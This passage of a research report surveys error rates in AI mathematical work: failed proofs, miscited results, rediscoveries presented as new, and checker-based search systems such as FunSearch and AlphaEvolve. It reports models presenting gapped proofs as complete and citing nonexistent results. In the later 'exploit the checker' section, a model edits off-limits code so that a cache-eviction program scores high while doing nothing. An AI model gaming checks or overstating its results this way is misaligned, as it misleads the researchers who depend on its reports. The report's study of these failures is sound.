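The referees noted no such admission in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five failed answers. OpenAI supplied the model's prompt, which included the instruction to "not return until a complete proof is achieved". This discourages a model from admitting that it is stuck, so the 50% error rate may reflect the prompt as well as the model.

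A pass did not always mean a full solution either. Problem 3 is to find the values of p for which a certain weighted sum of random zeros and ones is at least its average value, p, with probability at least p. Nobody knows the complete answer. The contributors had proved that this holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, while ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. Referees accepted ProofCouncil's proof as correct and partly new, although it did not include the link to a known conjecture on which the contributors' proof depends.

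### Where the proofs break

Referees repeatedly found AI proofs that covered routine steps in meticulous detail but the hardest step only briefly. There, a proof might appeal to "standard arguments" or cite a paper for a result that the paper does not contain.

The most blatant case was Problem 4, a question about maps between four-dimensional boxes contributed by Larry Guth. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that it wrongly attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers, which contains no such result. The theorem was essentially the statement that the model had to prove, and the model deduced the answer from it with almost no further work.

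The error in its answer to Problem 5 was much harder to see. The question was whether a certain equation with random noise has at most one long-run equilibrium. The model presented its proof as complete and unconditional, but it cited a result as true everywhere when it is true only almost everywhere, meaning that it may fail in cases with total probability zero. The problem is hard because of those cases. Abouzaid and colleagues think that a non-expert would struggle to isolate this mistake.

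On Problem 3, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each relied on a pair of unproved lemmas (intermediate results) that were not in the sources they cited. The two pairs were closely similar. Referees constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas, and even a weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would have settled an open conjecture. Both systems use the same underlying model, so their agreement on the lemmas was poor evidence that the lemmas were true.

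Referees flagged incorrect citations in at least six of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers, but still passed two of them because the mathematics was sound. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a published proof of a related theorem without properly crediting it.

A failed proof may still have a true conclusion. Most of the second-batch problems asked for a proof of a given statement or for an answer that the contributors already knew, so referees were mainly judging the argument. For example, ProofCouncil failed on Problem 8 because it relied on a supposed result from the literature that is not there. The referees suspect that the result is true, but expect a proof to need substantial work. On Problems 1 and 8, Momus tried to prove the opposite of the right answer, which is a worse error than a gap in a proof for someone who only needs to know whether a theorem holds.

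How long a problem had taken people did not predict whether the systems would fail on it. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians four or five months of serious effort, and two systems produced essentially flawless proofs. Guth had solved Problem 4 in about two weeks of part-time work, and every system failed on it. Problem 7 was the only one that all four systems solved. It asked whether a newly defined geometric object always has a certain property, and one counterexample was enough to show that it does not. The contributors had found theirs within a few hours.

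Before the test, the contributors of Problem 8 estimated that a sufficiently advanced system would have a 60–70% chance of finding the right construction and a 40–50% chance of verifying it correctly. None of the four systems completed the verification, although the UCLA harness made enough progress that an expert might be able to finish the proof.

### Negative marks for wrong proofs

First Proof (2026) tested five systems between 2 and 5 October on ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most 12 pages. Thirty reviewers graded the anonymised answers, scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The organisers changed the scoring for the third batch so that a system could lose points for a wrong proof.

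*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a correctness scale from −1 to 1. An answer passed if its average score was at least 0.5, and an unanswered problem scored zero. If a wrong proof loses as many points as a right one earns, the threshold from Kalai and colleagues implies that a system should submit only proofs that are more likely right than wrong.

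Siege, a harness from Anthropic, used the option to abstain on five of the ten problems. The table gives the passes from Jiang and colleagues and the main models from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). Every submitted answer below the pass mark counts as wrong.

| System (main models) | Answered | Passed | Success rate | Claim error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil (GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others) | 10 | 9 | 90% | 10% |
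| GPT-6 Astra alone | 10 | 7 | 70% | 30% |
| MerLean (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol) | 10 | 4 | 40% | 60% |
| Siege (Claude Opus 5.5) | 5 | 3 | 30% | 40% |
| Humanize (Kimi K3) | 10 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Siege solved fewer problems than MerLean, but a smaller share of its submitted proofs was wrong. If each pass earned one point and each failure lost one, Siege would score +1 and MerLean −2. But Siege's five answers are too few to show which system is more reliable. The 95% interval for Siege's error rate is 12% to 77%, and MerLean's is 31% to 83%.

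The two best results came from ProofCouncil, which had one failure, and GPT-6 Astra, which had three. These counts are compatible with true error rates of 2% to 40% for ProofCouncil and 11% to 60% for GPT-6 Astra. Both did much better than Aletheia did on the Erdős list, but most of the improvement can't confidently be credited to the models, because every First Proof problem was known to have a short solution.

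Error rates depended heavily on the harness. ProofCouncil, MerLean and the single-prompt system all used GPT-6 Astra, yet their error rates ranged from 10% to 60%. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, while GPT-6 Astra alone cost $36. Spending more does not reliably reduce errors, though. In the second batch, the UCLA harness cost $4,799 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117, but they received passing grades on the same number of problems.

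Humanize was the only entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. All its answers contained major errors. The reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

First Proof reports that citations improved substantially but still lagged behind the proofs. In June, referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least eight of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers. In October, reviewers found adequate citations in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers, although seven passed on correctness. Seven of ProofCouncil's ten answers had adequate citations.

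Jiang and colleagues also ran their own harness, Ansatz, on the third-batch problems, and its language-model verifier accepted complete solutions to nine of the ten. No expert has graded those solutions, so they can't go in the same table. Their earlier experiment on the second-batch problems shows how much the choice of verifier can matter. When the agents that wrote the arguments reviewed them, they rejected 3 of 831. A fresh verifier then rejected 20 of 206 that had passed this self-review, which was enough to overturn the solution to one of the seven problems initially marked as solved. The 206 were not drawn entirely at random, so the two rejection rates are not strictly comparable, but the agents clearly missed errors in their own arguments.

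### Why the batches do not make a trend

Both the test and the entrants changed with each batch, so comparing the three batches doesn't reliably show whether error rates are falling. In February participants ran their own systems and nobody formally graded the results. In June the organisers ran the systems and editors assigned verdicts. In October the limit on human proofs rose from eight pages to 12 and reviewers gave numerical scores, so it is unclear whether a proof that needed "minor revisions" in June would have averaged 0.5 in October.

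The mix of entrants can also hide an improvement or create the appearance of one. Across all systems, 22 of 39 answers failed in the second batch and 22 of 45 in the third. The failure rate fell only slightly, partly because the third batch included an open-weight system that failed every time. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model, the two entrants in both batches, each did better in the third, in October, when both used newer underlying models.

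Ten problems are too few for a good comparison, even for one entrant. OpenAI's model went from five passes to seven. If its true success rate had been 60% both times, its two scores would still have differed by two or more about half the time by chance. Pooling the answers from all the systems doesn't solve this, because they worked on the same ten problems and often used the same model, so one unusually hard problem can cause several failures.

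Contributors also chose problems with short proofs and a non-standard idea, and the organisers balanced them by field and difficulty, so the problems are not a random sample of mathematics. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead samples conjectures from recent papers. These are closer to what a working mathematician might give a model, but nobody knows in advance whether a sampled conjecture is true.

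### OpenAI's manuscripts and the Navier–Stokes claim

The most ambitious AI proofs have so far had the least systematic grading. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. On 6 October, it published 722 more manuscripts from the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

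Nobody appears to have published an independent grading of the 722 manuscripts, or of a random sample of them, so the share of their claims that are wrong is unknown. It can't be estimated from a few confirmed results or exposed errors, because people tend to check the claims that interest them most. Checking is also slow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes mathematicians' complaints that AI companies have flooded the field with papers that are almost impossible for people to understand.

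The Navier–Stokes proof has had closer scrutiny. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean code does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, so the mismatch is unlikely to invalidate the result. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check supports only the proof in the code, and people still have to check the one in the paper.

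OpenAI announced three more major results on 26 October. It released the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. For the third, OpenAI claimed its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. This is part of another of the seven prize problems. OpenAI at first withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it.

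The committee later released the Lean code with its own assessment, and the dispute moved from whether the proof was valid to what it proved. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that the code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes unless the solver also proves further properties. Woit is a harsh critic of the whole announcement, and his is one reading, published soon after the release. If he is right, the Yang–Mills result is technically correct but doesn't answer the prize question, like Aletheia's 50 valid answers to the wrong Erdős problems. A proof checker can't settle whether a proof answers the intended problem, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) also stress in *From Solvers to Research*.

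## How often is a result presented as new already known?

A proof can be correct and answer the intended question, but the claim that it is new can be false. False claims of novelty should be counted separately from other errors, because a rediscovered theorem is much weaker evidence that a model can make discoveries.

### Aletheia's 13 answers

Experts sorted the 13 meaningfully correct answers from Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems into four groups.

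| What the experts concluded | Erdős problems | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seemingly new solution | 652, 1051 | 2 |
| Seemingly new solution to one part | 654, 935, 1040 | 3 |
| Rediscovery | 397, 659, 1089 | 3 |
| Solution that Aletheia found in the literature | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 5 |

In each of the last five answers, Aletheia correctly identified a published solution to a problem that the database wrongly listed as open, so these are not false claims of novelty. Aletheia worked out the other eight answers itself, and three of them (38%) were rediscoveries. The 95% interval is wide, from 14% to 69%, because there are so few cases.

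Counting only the seemingly new solutions lowers the success rate from 13 out of 700 to 5 out of 700, or 0.7%. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang and colleagues point out that the 13 include both new and old solutions, and that nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

The number of new solutions had once been nine. It fell as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts, and Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to earlier publications, not to mathematical mistakes. The number may have fallen again since. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, from November 2026, credits Aletheia with four solutions but doesn't explain the lower number, so its author may count differently.

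### How earlier solutions stay hidden

Problem 397 is about central binomial coefficients, the numbers C(2m, m) that count the ways to choose m things from 2m. It asks whether a product of some of these numbers can equal a product of others in only finitely many ways. Aletheia found a formula that gives infinitely many examples, starting with

C(6,3) × C(8,4) × C(100,50) = C(4,2) × C(12,6) × C(98,49)

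GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, later found the same solution together. No one recognised the question as one from China's 2012 olympiad selection test until afterwards.

Problem 1089 is to find how many points in a space of many dimensions are enough to guarantee a given number of different distances between them. The answer appeared in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors apparently didn't know that Erdős had posed the problem. Aletheia never opened that paper during its run, but the paper's sequel appears many times in its log. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without credit. Such copying can be missed in the logs, which record what a model looked up but not what it absorbed in training.

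Sometimes the earlier work only partly matches the result. For Problem 659, Feng and colleagues found essentially the same result in a 2014 blog post, but the post's argument left out one of the cases needed for a full solution. They still classed Aletheia's answer as a rediscovery, though a more generous grader might not have.

Models can also reach a known result without copying it. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with a recent paper on gradient descent, a method that minimises a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The paper's first version proved that a certain property holds for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the function's slope can change. A revised version raised the limit to 1.75/L, which is the best possible. GPT-5 Pro, given only the first version and without searching the web,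 proved the property up to 1.5/L by a different argument from the revised paper's. The proof was correct and probably the model's own, but it would not have been an advance, because the revised paper already contained a stronger result.

Feng and colleagues call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty", because they may have missed earlier solutions. They find it highly plausible that people had already discovered all five seemingly new ones, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and thought them too minor to publish. Their experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself. They also say human results very rarely turn out to be redundant in this way, but they give no count of human rediscoveries to compare with the three in eight.

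### GPT-5 and the ten "open" problems

Calling a problem "open" is a weaker claim than it sounds. According to Bubeck and colleagues, it roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and did not find one.

In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT one of these problems, and it pointed him to a reference. Scientific American reports that he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Some public accounts credited GPT-5 with solving the ten problems, although it had found published solutions. The false claim of novelty came from people's descriptions of the work, so a grader who looked only at the model's answers would have counted ten successful literature searches.

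People on social media soon made the same mistake with GPT-5.2 Pro's answer to Problem 333, briefly celebrating it as the first solution to an Erdős problem produced entirely by AI. But Aletheia had already traced the solution to a 1977 paper by Erdős and D. J. Newman that predates the question.

When an AI system solved Problem 728 in early 2026, Tao wrote that in most previous cases someone had later found a solution in the literature. That would put the early rate of false novelty above one half, although he gave no exact count, and people had helped the models in some of those cases. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT 5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* also reports his warning that many of the easier problems have never been seriously studied, so a problem may have been on the list for decades without anyone trying hard to solve it.

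### Research proposals that experts traced to earlier papers

A research proposal is harder to trace than a theorem, because its author can describe an old method in completely different words. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 NLP experts to presume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals generated with the program Si and colleagues had used in their study of research ideas. Another four were examples Si and colleagues had published, and ten were showcase papers from The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers.

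The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. For each score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed. The table shows the scores after these adjustments.

| Score | Meaning | Documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Method matches one or two earlier papers point by point | 9 |
| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier works | 9 |
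| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match | 16 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 |
| 1 | Completely original | 2 |

Gupta and Pruthi count scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. The source authors confirmed 12 such cases, or 24% of the documents (95% interval 14–37%). Including six cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source authors raises the share to 36%.

One confirmed copy was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal from Si and colleagues' published examples. Its method for judging how sure a model is of an answer matched a 2023 paper step by step, with the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" renamed a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the original study did not notice the match, but they were scoring novelty, excitement and feasibility and had not been asked to look for a source.

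A search for copying can therefore find cases that ordinary review misses, but people who expect plagiarism may also mistake a loose similarity for it. Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge this risk, and it seems to have been real, since six of the 18 suspected copies that source authors judged ended up with a score of 3 or 2. Confirmation by source authors is only a partial safeguard, because researchers may be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources.

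The study also has no comparison group of human-written proposals. Researchers often reinvent or recombine old methods too, so the 24% does not show that models do this more than people. The figure also comes from older systems; the 36 new proposals were written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 2024 model that generated the ideas in the execution study.

Software was a poor substitute for the experts at detecting copied work. The program that generated the proposals also checked them for copying, but it discarded only about 1%. Gupta and Pruthi then had GPT-4o disguise 480 real papers as new proposals. A model shown a proposal and its source side by side recognised about 89% of the copies. Finding the source was harder, and with an academic search engine Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 51% of the copies and GPT-4o caught 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 it was given.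 Gupta and Pruthi expect real cases to be harder to catch, because GPT-4o was told to copy a single paper, whereas research systems are designed to produce new ideas.

### The enzyme dispute

Unpublished work is even harder to search. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a "novel enzyme system" in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which read RNA and make matching DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching genetic data, and one found a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction.

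Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and that a company he had advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. His team had not published its findings but had shared them with Claude, including drafts of a manuscript and of his dissertation. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco who knew of the work, said many people in the field were aware of these systems.

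Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It also said that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations and that the company's biology team could not see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that Anthropic had acknowledged that earlier research identified the reverse transcriptase. Anthropic claims that the repeating pattern beside that enzyme is new, but Mestre says his team found the pattern more than a year earlier.

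The two sides disagree more about credit than about the biology. If Mestre is right, Claude's finding was not new to specialists, but Anthropic's statement about publications could still be true. Mestre also suspects that Claude drew on his work, partly because the agents used the same 2022 experiment that his team had analysed. He concedes that "coincidences happen", and no evidence has established that Anthropic used his material. When OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August, some researchers had similarly suspected that key ideas came from their unpublished work.

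### Why a proof checker can't help

A proof checker does not check whether a theorem has already been proved in the literature. Aristotle translated several of GPT-5.2 Pro's proofs of Erdős problems into Lean, but some of those problems already had published solutions.

Comparing each new theorem with a library of machine-readable ones wouldn't reliably show whether it was already known, because only a tiny proportion of research mathematics exists in that form. The comparison could also miss an earlier result that is more general or uses different terms. *FrontierMath Erdos* describes a benchmark whose problems are all stated in Lean, but warns that experts may still need considerable time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one.

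For a fixed set of results, further searching almost always raises the measured rate of false novelty. A search can show that a seemingly new result was already known, but failing to find a source does not prove that none exists. The rate falls only if someone shows that a supposed match was mistaken, as the source authors did for six of Gupta and Pruthi's cases. If the remaining matches are correct, the measured rate equals the true rate multiplied by the share of earlier sources that the search found. If the experts found four in five of the sources behind the 50 documents, the 12 confirmed copies would imply 15 copies in total, or 30%. If they found only half, the true share would be 48%.

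## What share of raw candidates fails in systems with an automatic checker?

Some systems avoid slow expert grading by having a program check every candidate. The best known are FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, and its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve. Such systems can generate millions of candidates and show people only the few that pass, so almost every raw candidate can fail while the published results contain hardly any errors. Few papers count the failures, so the share has to be estimated from several kinds of evidence.

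### How the search works

FunSearch prompts a language model to write a short program that builds a mathematical object, rather than to produce the object directly. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it to look for large cap sets. There are 6,561 lists of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists clash if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three clash, and mathematicians want to know how large it can be.

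Before the search starts, a person writes a checker, which confirms that a collection is a cap set and counts its members. The person also writes a skeleton, a fixed program that goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one unless it would cause a clash. The model writes only the function that sets the priorities. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. It picks two earlier programs from a database, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt with the lower-scoring one first.
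2. The model writes a new version.
3. The checker runs the new version, with a limit of 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory for cap sets, and scores the result.
4. FunSearch discards the program if it broke those limits or gave invalid output. Otherwise it stores the program with its score, even if the score is poor.

FunSearch splits its database into ten separate populations, or islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. Every four hours it empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island.

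AlphaEvolve runs a similar loop on bigger programs. According to *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), it can change a whole file of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch changes a single function of at most 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of samples from the model, while FunSearch uses millions.

Many of AlphaEvolve's candidates are search programs. Each gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and may try millions of constructions in that time. A program can succeed even if almost all the constructions it tried were bad, so the failure rate per program is a poor guide to the failure rate per construction.

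### How often a whole run succeeds

A candidate in such a search can fail to run, give invalid output, give valid output that doesn't improve on the record, or set a new record. In the cap set problem, the skeleton skips any list that would cause a clash, so even a poor priority function yields a real cap set, though perhaps a small one, as long as it runs properly. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, think FunSearch is most useful for problems of this kind, where a rigorous program supervises an imprecise one.

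Whether a small cap set counts as a failure depends on what the system claims about it. The system would be right to call it a cap set, but the claim that it is larger than any known cap set would be false for nearly every candidate.

FunSearch's published statistics don't sort programs into these four groups. They count whole runs, each of which may include a million programs or more. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* gives these results:

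| Target | Runs that reached it |
| --- | --- |
| Cap set with 512 members in eight dimensions, a new record | 4 of 140 |
| Full admissible set I(15, 10) | 2 of 5 |
| Full admissible set I(12, 7) | 3 of 5 |
| Bin-packing rule that beats two standard rules | 10 of 10 |

Admissible sets are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones, and bin packing means fitting items into as few containers as possible. The range from 3% to 100% mostly reflects how high each target was. The bin-packing runs only had to beat two simple, long-established rules. They used 0.44% more bins than a reference minimum, compared with 3.90% for the better rule. The cap set runs had to beat the best result mathematicians had ever found. All 15 runs on admissible sets improved the best known lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow, including those that never found a full set.

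The success rate per program is far lower than the rate per run. Finding the full I(15, 10) set took about two million programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that their results took on the order of a million programs. If each of the 140 cap set runs used about that many, one run reached 512 for every 35 million programs. This estimate is rough because a successful run may contain several programs that reach 512.

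The language model's suggestions almost always failed, but they were still much better than random edits to the code. When the team used random edits instead of the model, every run ended at least 240 vectors short of the 3,003 in the full I(15, 10) set, even after more than 50 million programs.

Runs with smaller budgets set no records. Ellenberg and colleagues rebuilt FunSearch for ordinary mathematicians and ran it eight times with each of seven models on the same cap set problem, spending between 50 cents and $20 per run. The best of the 56 runs reached 448. Even if each run had the original's 4-in-140 chance of success, all 56 would miss about one time in five, so this result doesn't show that their version is worse. The misses also suggest that the models weren't simply copying the record-breaking program, which had been public for more than a year and could have been in some models'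 training data.

Ellenberg and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a single run with 50 times the budget. Under each of two settings, the long run found a smaller cap set than the best of the model's eight short runs. They suspect that the model is too heavily influenced by its own earlier programs, which appear in every prompt. A search that goes wrong may then keep producing variations of the same poor idea, so its failures are not independent.

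### What happens to individual candidates

It is harder to find out how many programs ran at all. FunSearch's statistical analysis leaves out the programs that FunSearch discarded. Ellenberg and colleagues mention that all their models occasionally returned invalid Python, but their benchmark tables list only the best scores. Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 22,400 programs per run in *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs*, and their main charts track the 50 best.

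EvoTune, a system by Surina and colleagues, uses rejected candidates to train the model during the search. It shows the model pairs of good and bad outputs, and some pairs include a program that failed. Nearly every training run raised the average score, but raising the scores of the best programs took more careful tuning. Si and colleagues had similar difficulty when they trained a model to propose research ideas.

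*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest figures for rejected candidates. While a language model processes a text, it stores intermediate results in a cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. The paper describes a search for programs that decide what to delete from this cache. The search system checked each program's syntax, tested it on a small sample of tasks and, if it scored at least 45 out of 100, tested it again on a larger sample.

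Nearly all well-formed programs passed the syntax check, but only about 30–40% passed the small test. The other 60–70% ran but were not good enough or gave invalid output. In a longer search of 1,500 steps, about 12% of candidates survived. The paper describes this 12% in one place as the share that passed the small test and in another as the share that passed every stage, so it isn't clear at which stage the additional candidates failed.

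A score of 45 was a low bar, since an existing method called ChunkKV scored 85 at the same level of compression. The pass rate also depended heavily on the starting program. When the search began with a weak program, the best candidate in 500 steps scored 6.2. When it began with a program that already scored about 91, a short search improved the score by roughly 0.2 points. The 30–40% pass rate may therefore not apply to other searches or starting programs.

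Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, gives a complete log of a much smaller search. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote programs that pack a given number of circles, which may differ in size, into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The model made 14 proposals:

| Outcome | Proposals |
| --- | --- |
| No usable program | 1 |
| No improvement on the current best total | 5 |
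| Improvement on the current best total | 8 |

The failure rate of 6 in 14, or 43%, is far below FunSearch's, which may be partly because Sander counts any improvement on the search's own best result as a success, however small. The last four successes together added only about 0.02 to a total of nearly 60. The search also beat ten published records, and the website that keeps them has accepted the new results. However, the starting program had already beaten all ten before the model proposed anything, and it accounts for at least three quarters of the total gain over the old records.

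The failure rate depends on the problem as well as the method. When Sander tried the same approach on mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers, 75% of attempts to generate code failed. The preprint doesn't give the number of attempts.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from the mathematical literature. It matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. The researchers don't give totals for these outcomes, but they describe every problem they tried, including some they attempted only briefly. This fits Tao's view that researchers should disclose failures.

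The many matches are difficult to interpret. Some of the problems were already solved, so a match was the best possible outcome. On an open problem, a match shows that the search works but gives mathematicians nothing new. Georgiev and colleagues also think that experts using conventional methods could probably have produced some of the improvements. They consider AlphaEvolve good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to look for, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

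The outcomes on this list also depended on what people told the system, so they are joint results of the program and the person who wrote the prompt. One problem asked for small Nikodym sets, which are collections of points that satisfy a condition about lines, in a plane with q² points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The team then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, which is far more when q is large. It immediately came close and eventually succeeded.

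For some problems, the checker could test only part of the claim. The team wanted constructions that work for infinitely many prime numbers, but a program can check only finitely many. AlphaEvolve's score was an average over many large primes, so a high score was good evidence for a general pattern but not a proof. In one three-dimensional case, two other Google systems removed the doubt: Deep Think wrote a proof, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it themselves.

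### When candidates exploit the checker

A search for high scores will also find candidates that exploit mistakes in the scoring. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon" and describe one common cause. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the checker tests it only at whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) passes because it equals 1 at every whole number, although it drops to −1 halfway between them. The team also saw AlphaEvolve exploit unreliable answers when a cheap language model was part of the checker.

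Poudel and colleagues documented such a case. Their programs were supposed to delete 88% of the cache while losing as little accuracy as possible. In two searches, the winning program scored 95.6, almost the same as the model's 95.7 with its full cache. The team found these scores suspiciously high, checked the programs, and discovered that they had kept the entire cache.

The original code sorted the entries and returned the most important ones. The model deleted the few characters that selected those entries, so the program returned the whole sorted list. The checker measured accuracy but did not count the entries that remained. After the team restored the missing code, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, below the 84.6 of the best valid program.

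The same trick did more damage in the 1,500-step search. By step 1,073, the search had found a legitimate program that scored 90.7. At step 1,264, a program that kept the whole cache scored 95.6 and replaced it as the best result. The model had made this change in code that was supposed to be off limits, but the software gave the model no notice of this restriction and did not block the edit.

These failures matter even if they are few, because researchers usually publish the top result. Most of the candidates that passed the checker may have been legitimate, but the top result in each of those three searches was false. If exploiting a loophole in the checker earns a higher score than any legitimate solution can, one loophole is enough to make the published claim wrong, even if most accepted candidates are correct.

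### One error in 10,000

By the formula for checks, a system that generates mostly bad candidates can still publish reliable results. Suppose it generates a million candidates, of which 1,000 are good and 999,000 (99.9%) are bad. If the checker accepts every good candidate and only one in a million bad ones, the system publishes about 1,001 results, of which about one is wrong, so the claim error rate is about 0.1%.

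If the checker instead accepts one bad candidate in 10,000, about 100 bad results get through. The system now publishes 1,100 results, and 9% of them are wrong. The claim error rate is about 90 times what it was, even though the checker still rejects 99.99% of bad candidates.

The table shows how the share of published results that are wrong grows as good candidates become rarer, again assuming the checker accepts every good one.

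| Good candidates | Checker accepts 1 bad candidate in 1,000,000 | Checker accepts 1 bad candidate in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 99% |

FunSearch's record cap sets were probably rarer than the bottom row, so they would be worthless as evidence if the checker made even occasional mistakes. The checker can avoid mistakes by testing every case, because a set of 512 lists contains about 22 million groups of three and an ordinary computer can go through all of them. Anyone who doubts the result can write a new checker and run it on the published set.

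The example treats the checker's mistakes as random, which underestimates false acceptances in a search that learns from its scores. A fixed checker makes the same mistake every time a candidate has the same flaw. Once one flawed candidate scores well, FunSearch and similar systems put it in later prompts for the language model to imitate, so the rate of false acceptance rises during the search.

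An independent second check would catch most of these mistakes, and it takes little work because it only has to cover the results the first one accepted. In the example with 100 bad results among 1,100, a second checker that misses one bad result in 100, for reasons unrelated to the first checker's misses, would leave about one bad result. Poudel and colleagues' inspection of the suspicious programs was such a check. Sander's checker shares no code with the programs it tests, which reduces the same risk, although the search still uses its scores.

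### Formal proofs of open problems

Lean comes closest to a checker that never accepts a false result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses it to test models on 68 formal statements of problems that Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. A model succeeds if it proves the statement or its negation. Each model gets one attempt per problem, which ends when the model succeeds, has spent $300 or has worked for 72 hours.

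A separate program compares each submission with the original statement, to stop a model from proving something easier instead. It also rejects any assumption that isn't on an approved list and has Lean's core replay the whole proof. Persuasive writing can't get a false proof through, but a bug in Lean's core, in the comparison program or in the sealed environment where it runs could.

Epoch AI tested five models on the 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two, a success rate of 3% (95% interval 1% to 10%), and the others solved none. If every attempt had used its full $300, Astra's 68 attempts would have cost $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution. Including the other four models raises that maximum to $51,000 per solution.

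Astra's other 66 attempts ended without an accepted proof, so they count as abstentions, not wrong claims. This is the main difference from Aletheia's run on the Erdős list. Both systems failed on nearly all their problems, but only Aletheia's failures took up experts' time. As with FunSearch, the score counts only whether the last draft in each attempt passed, and the checker may have rejected many drafts before it.

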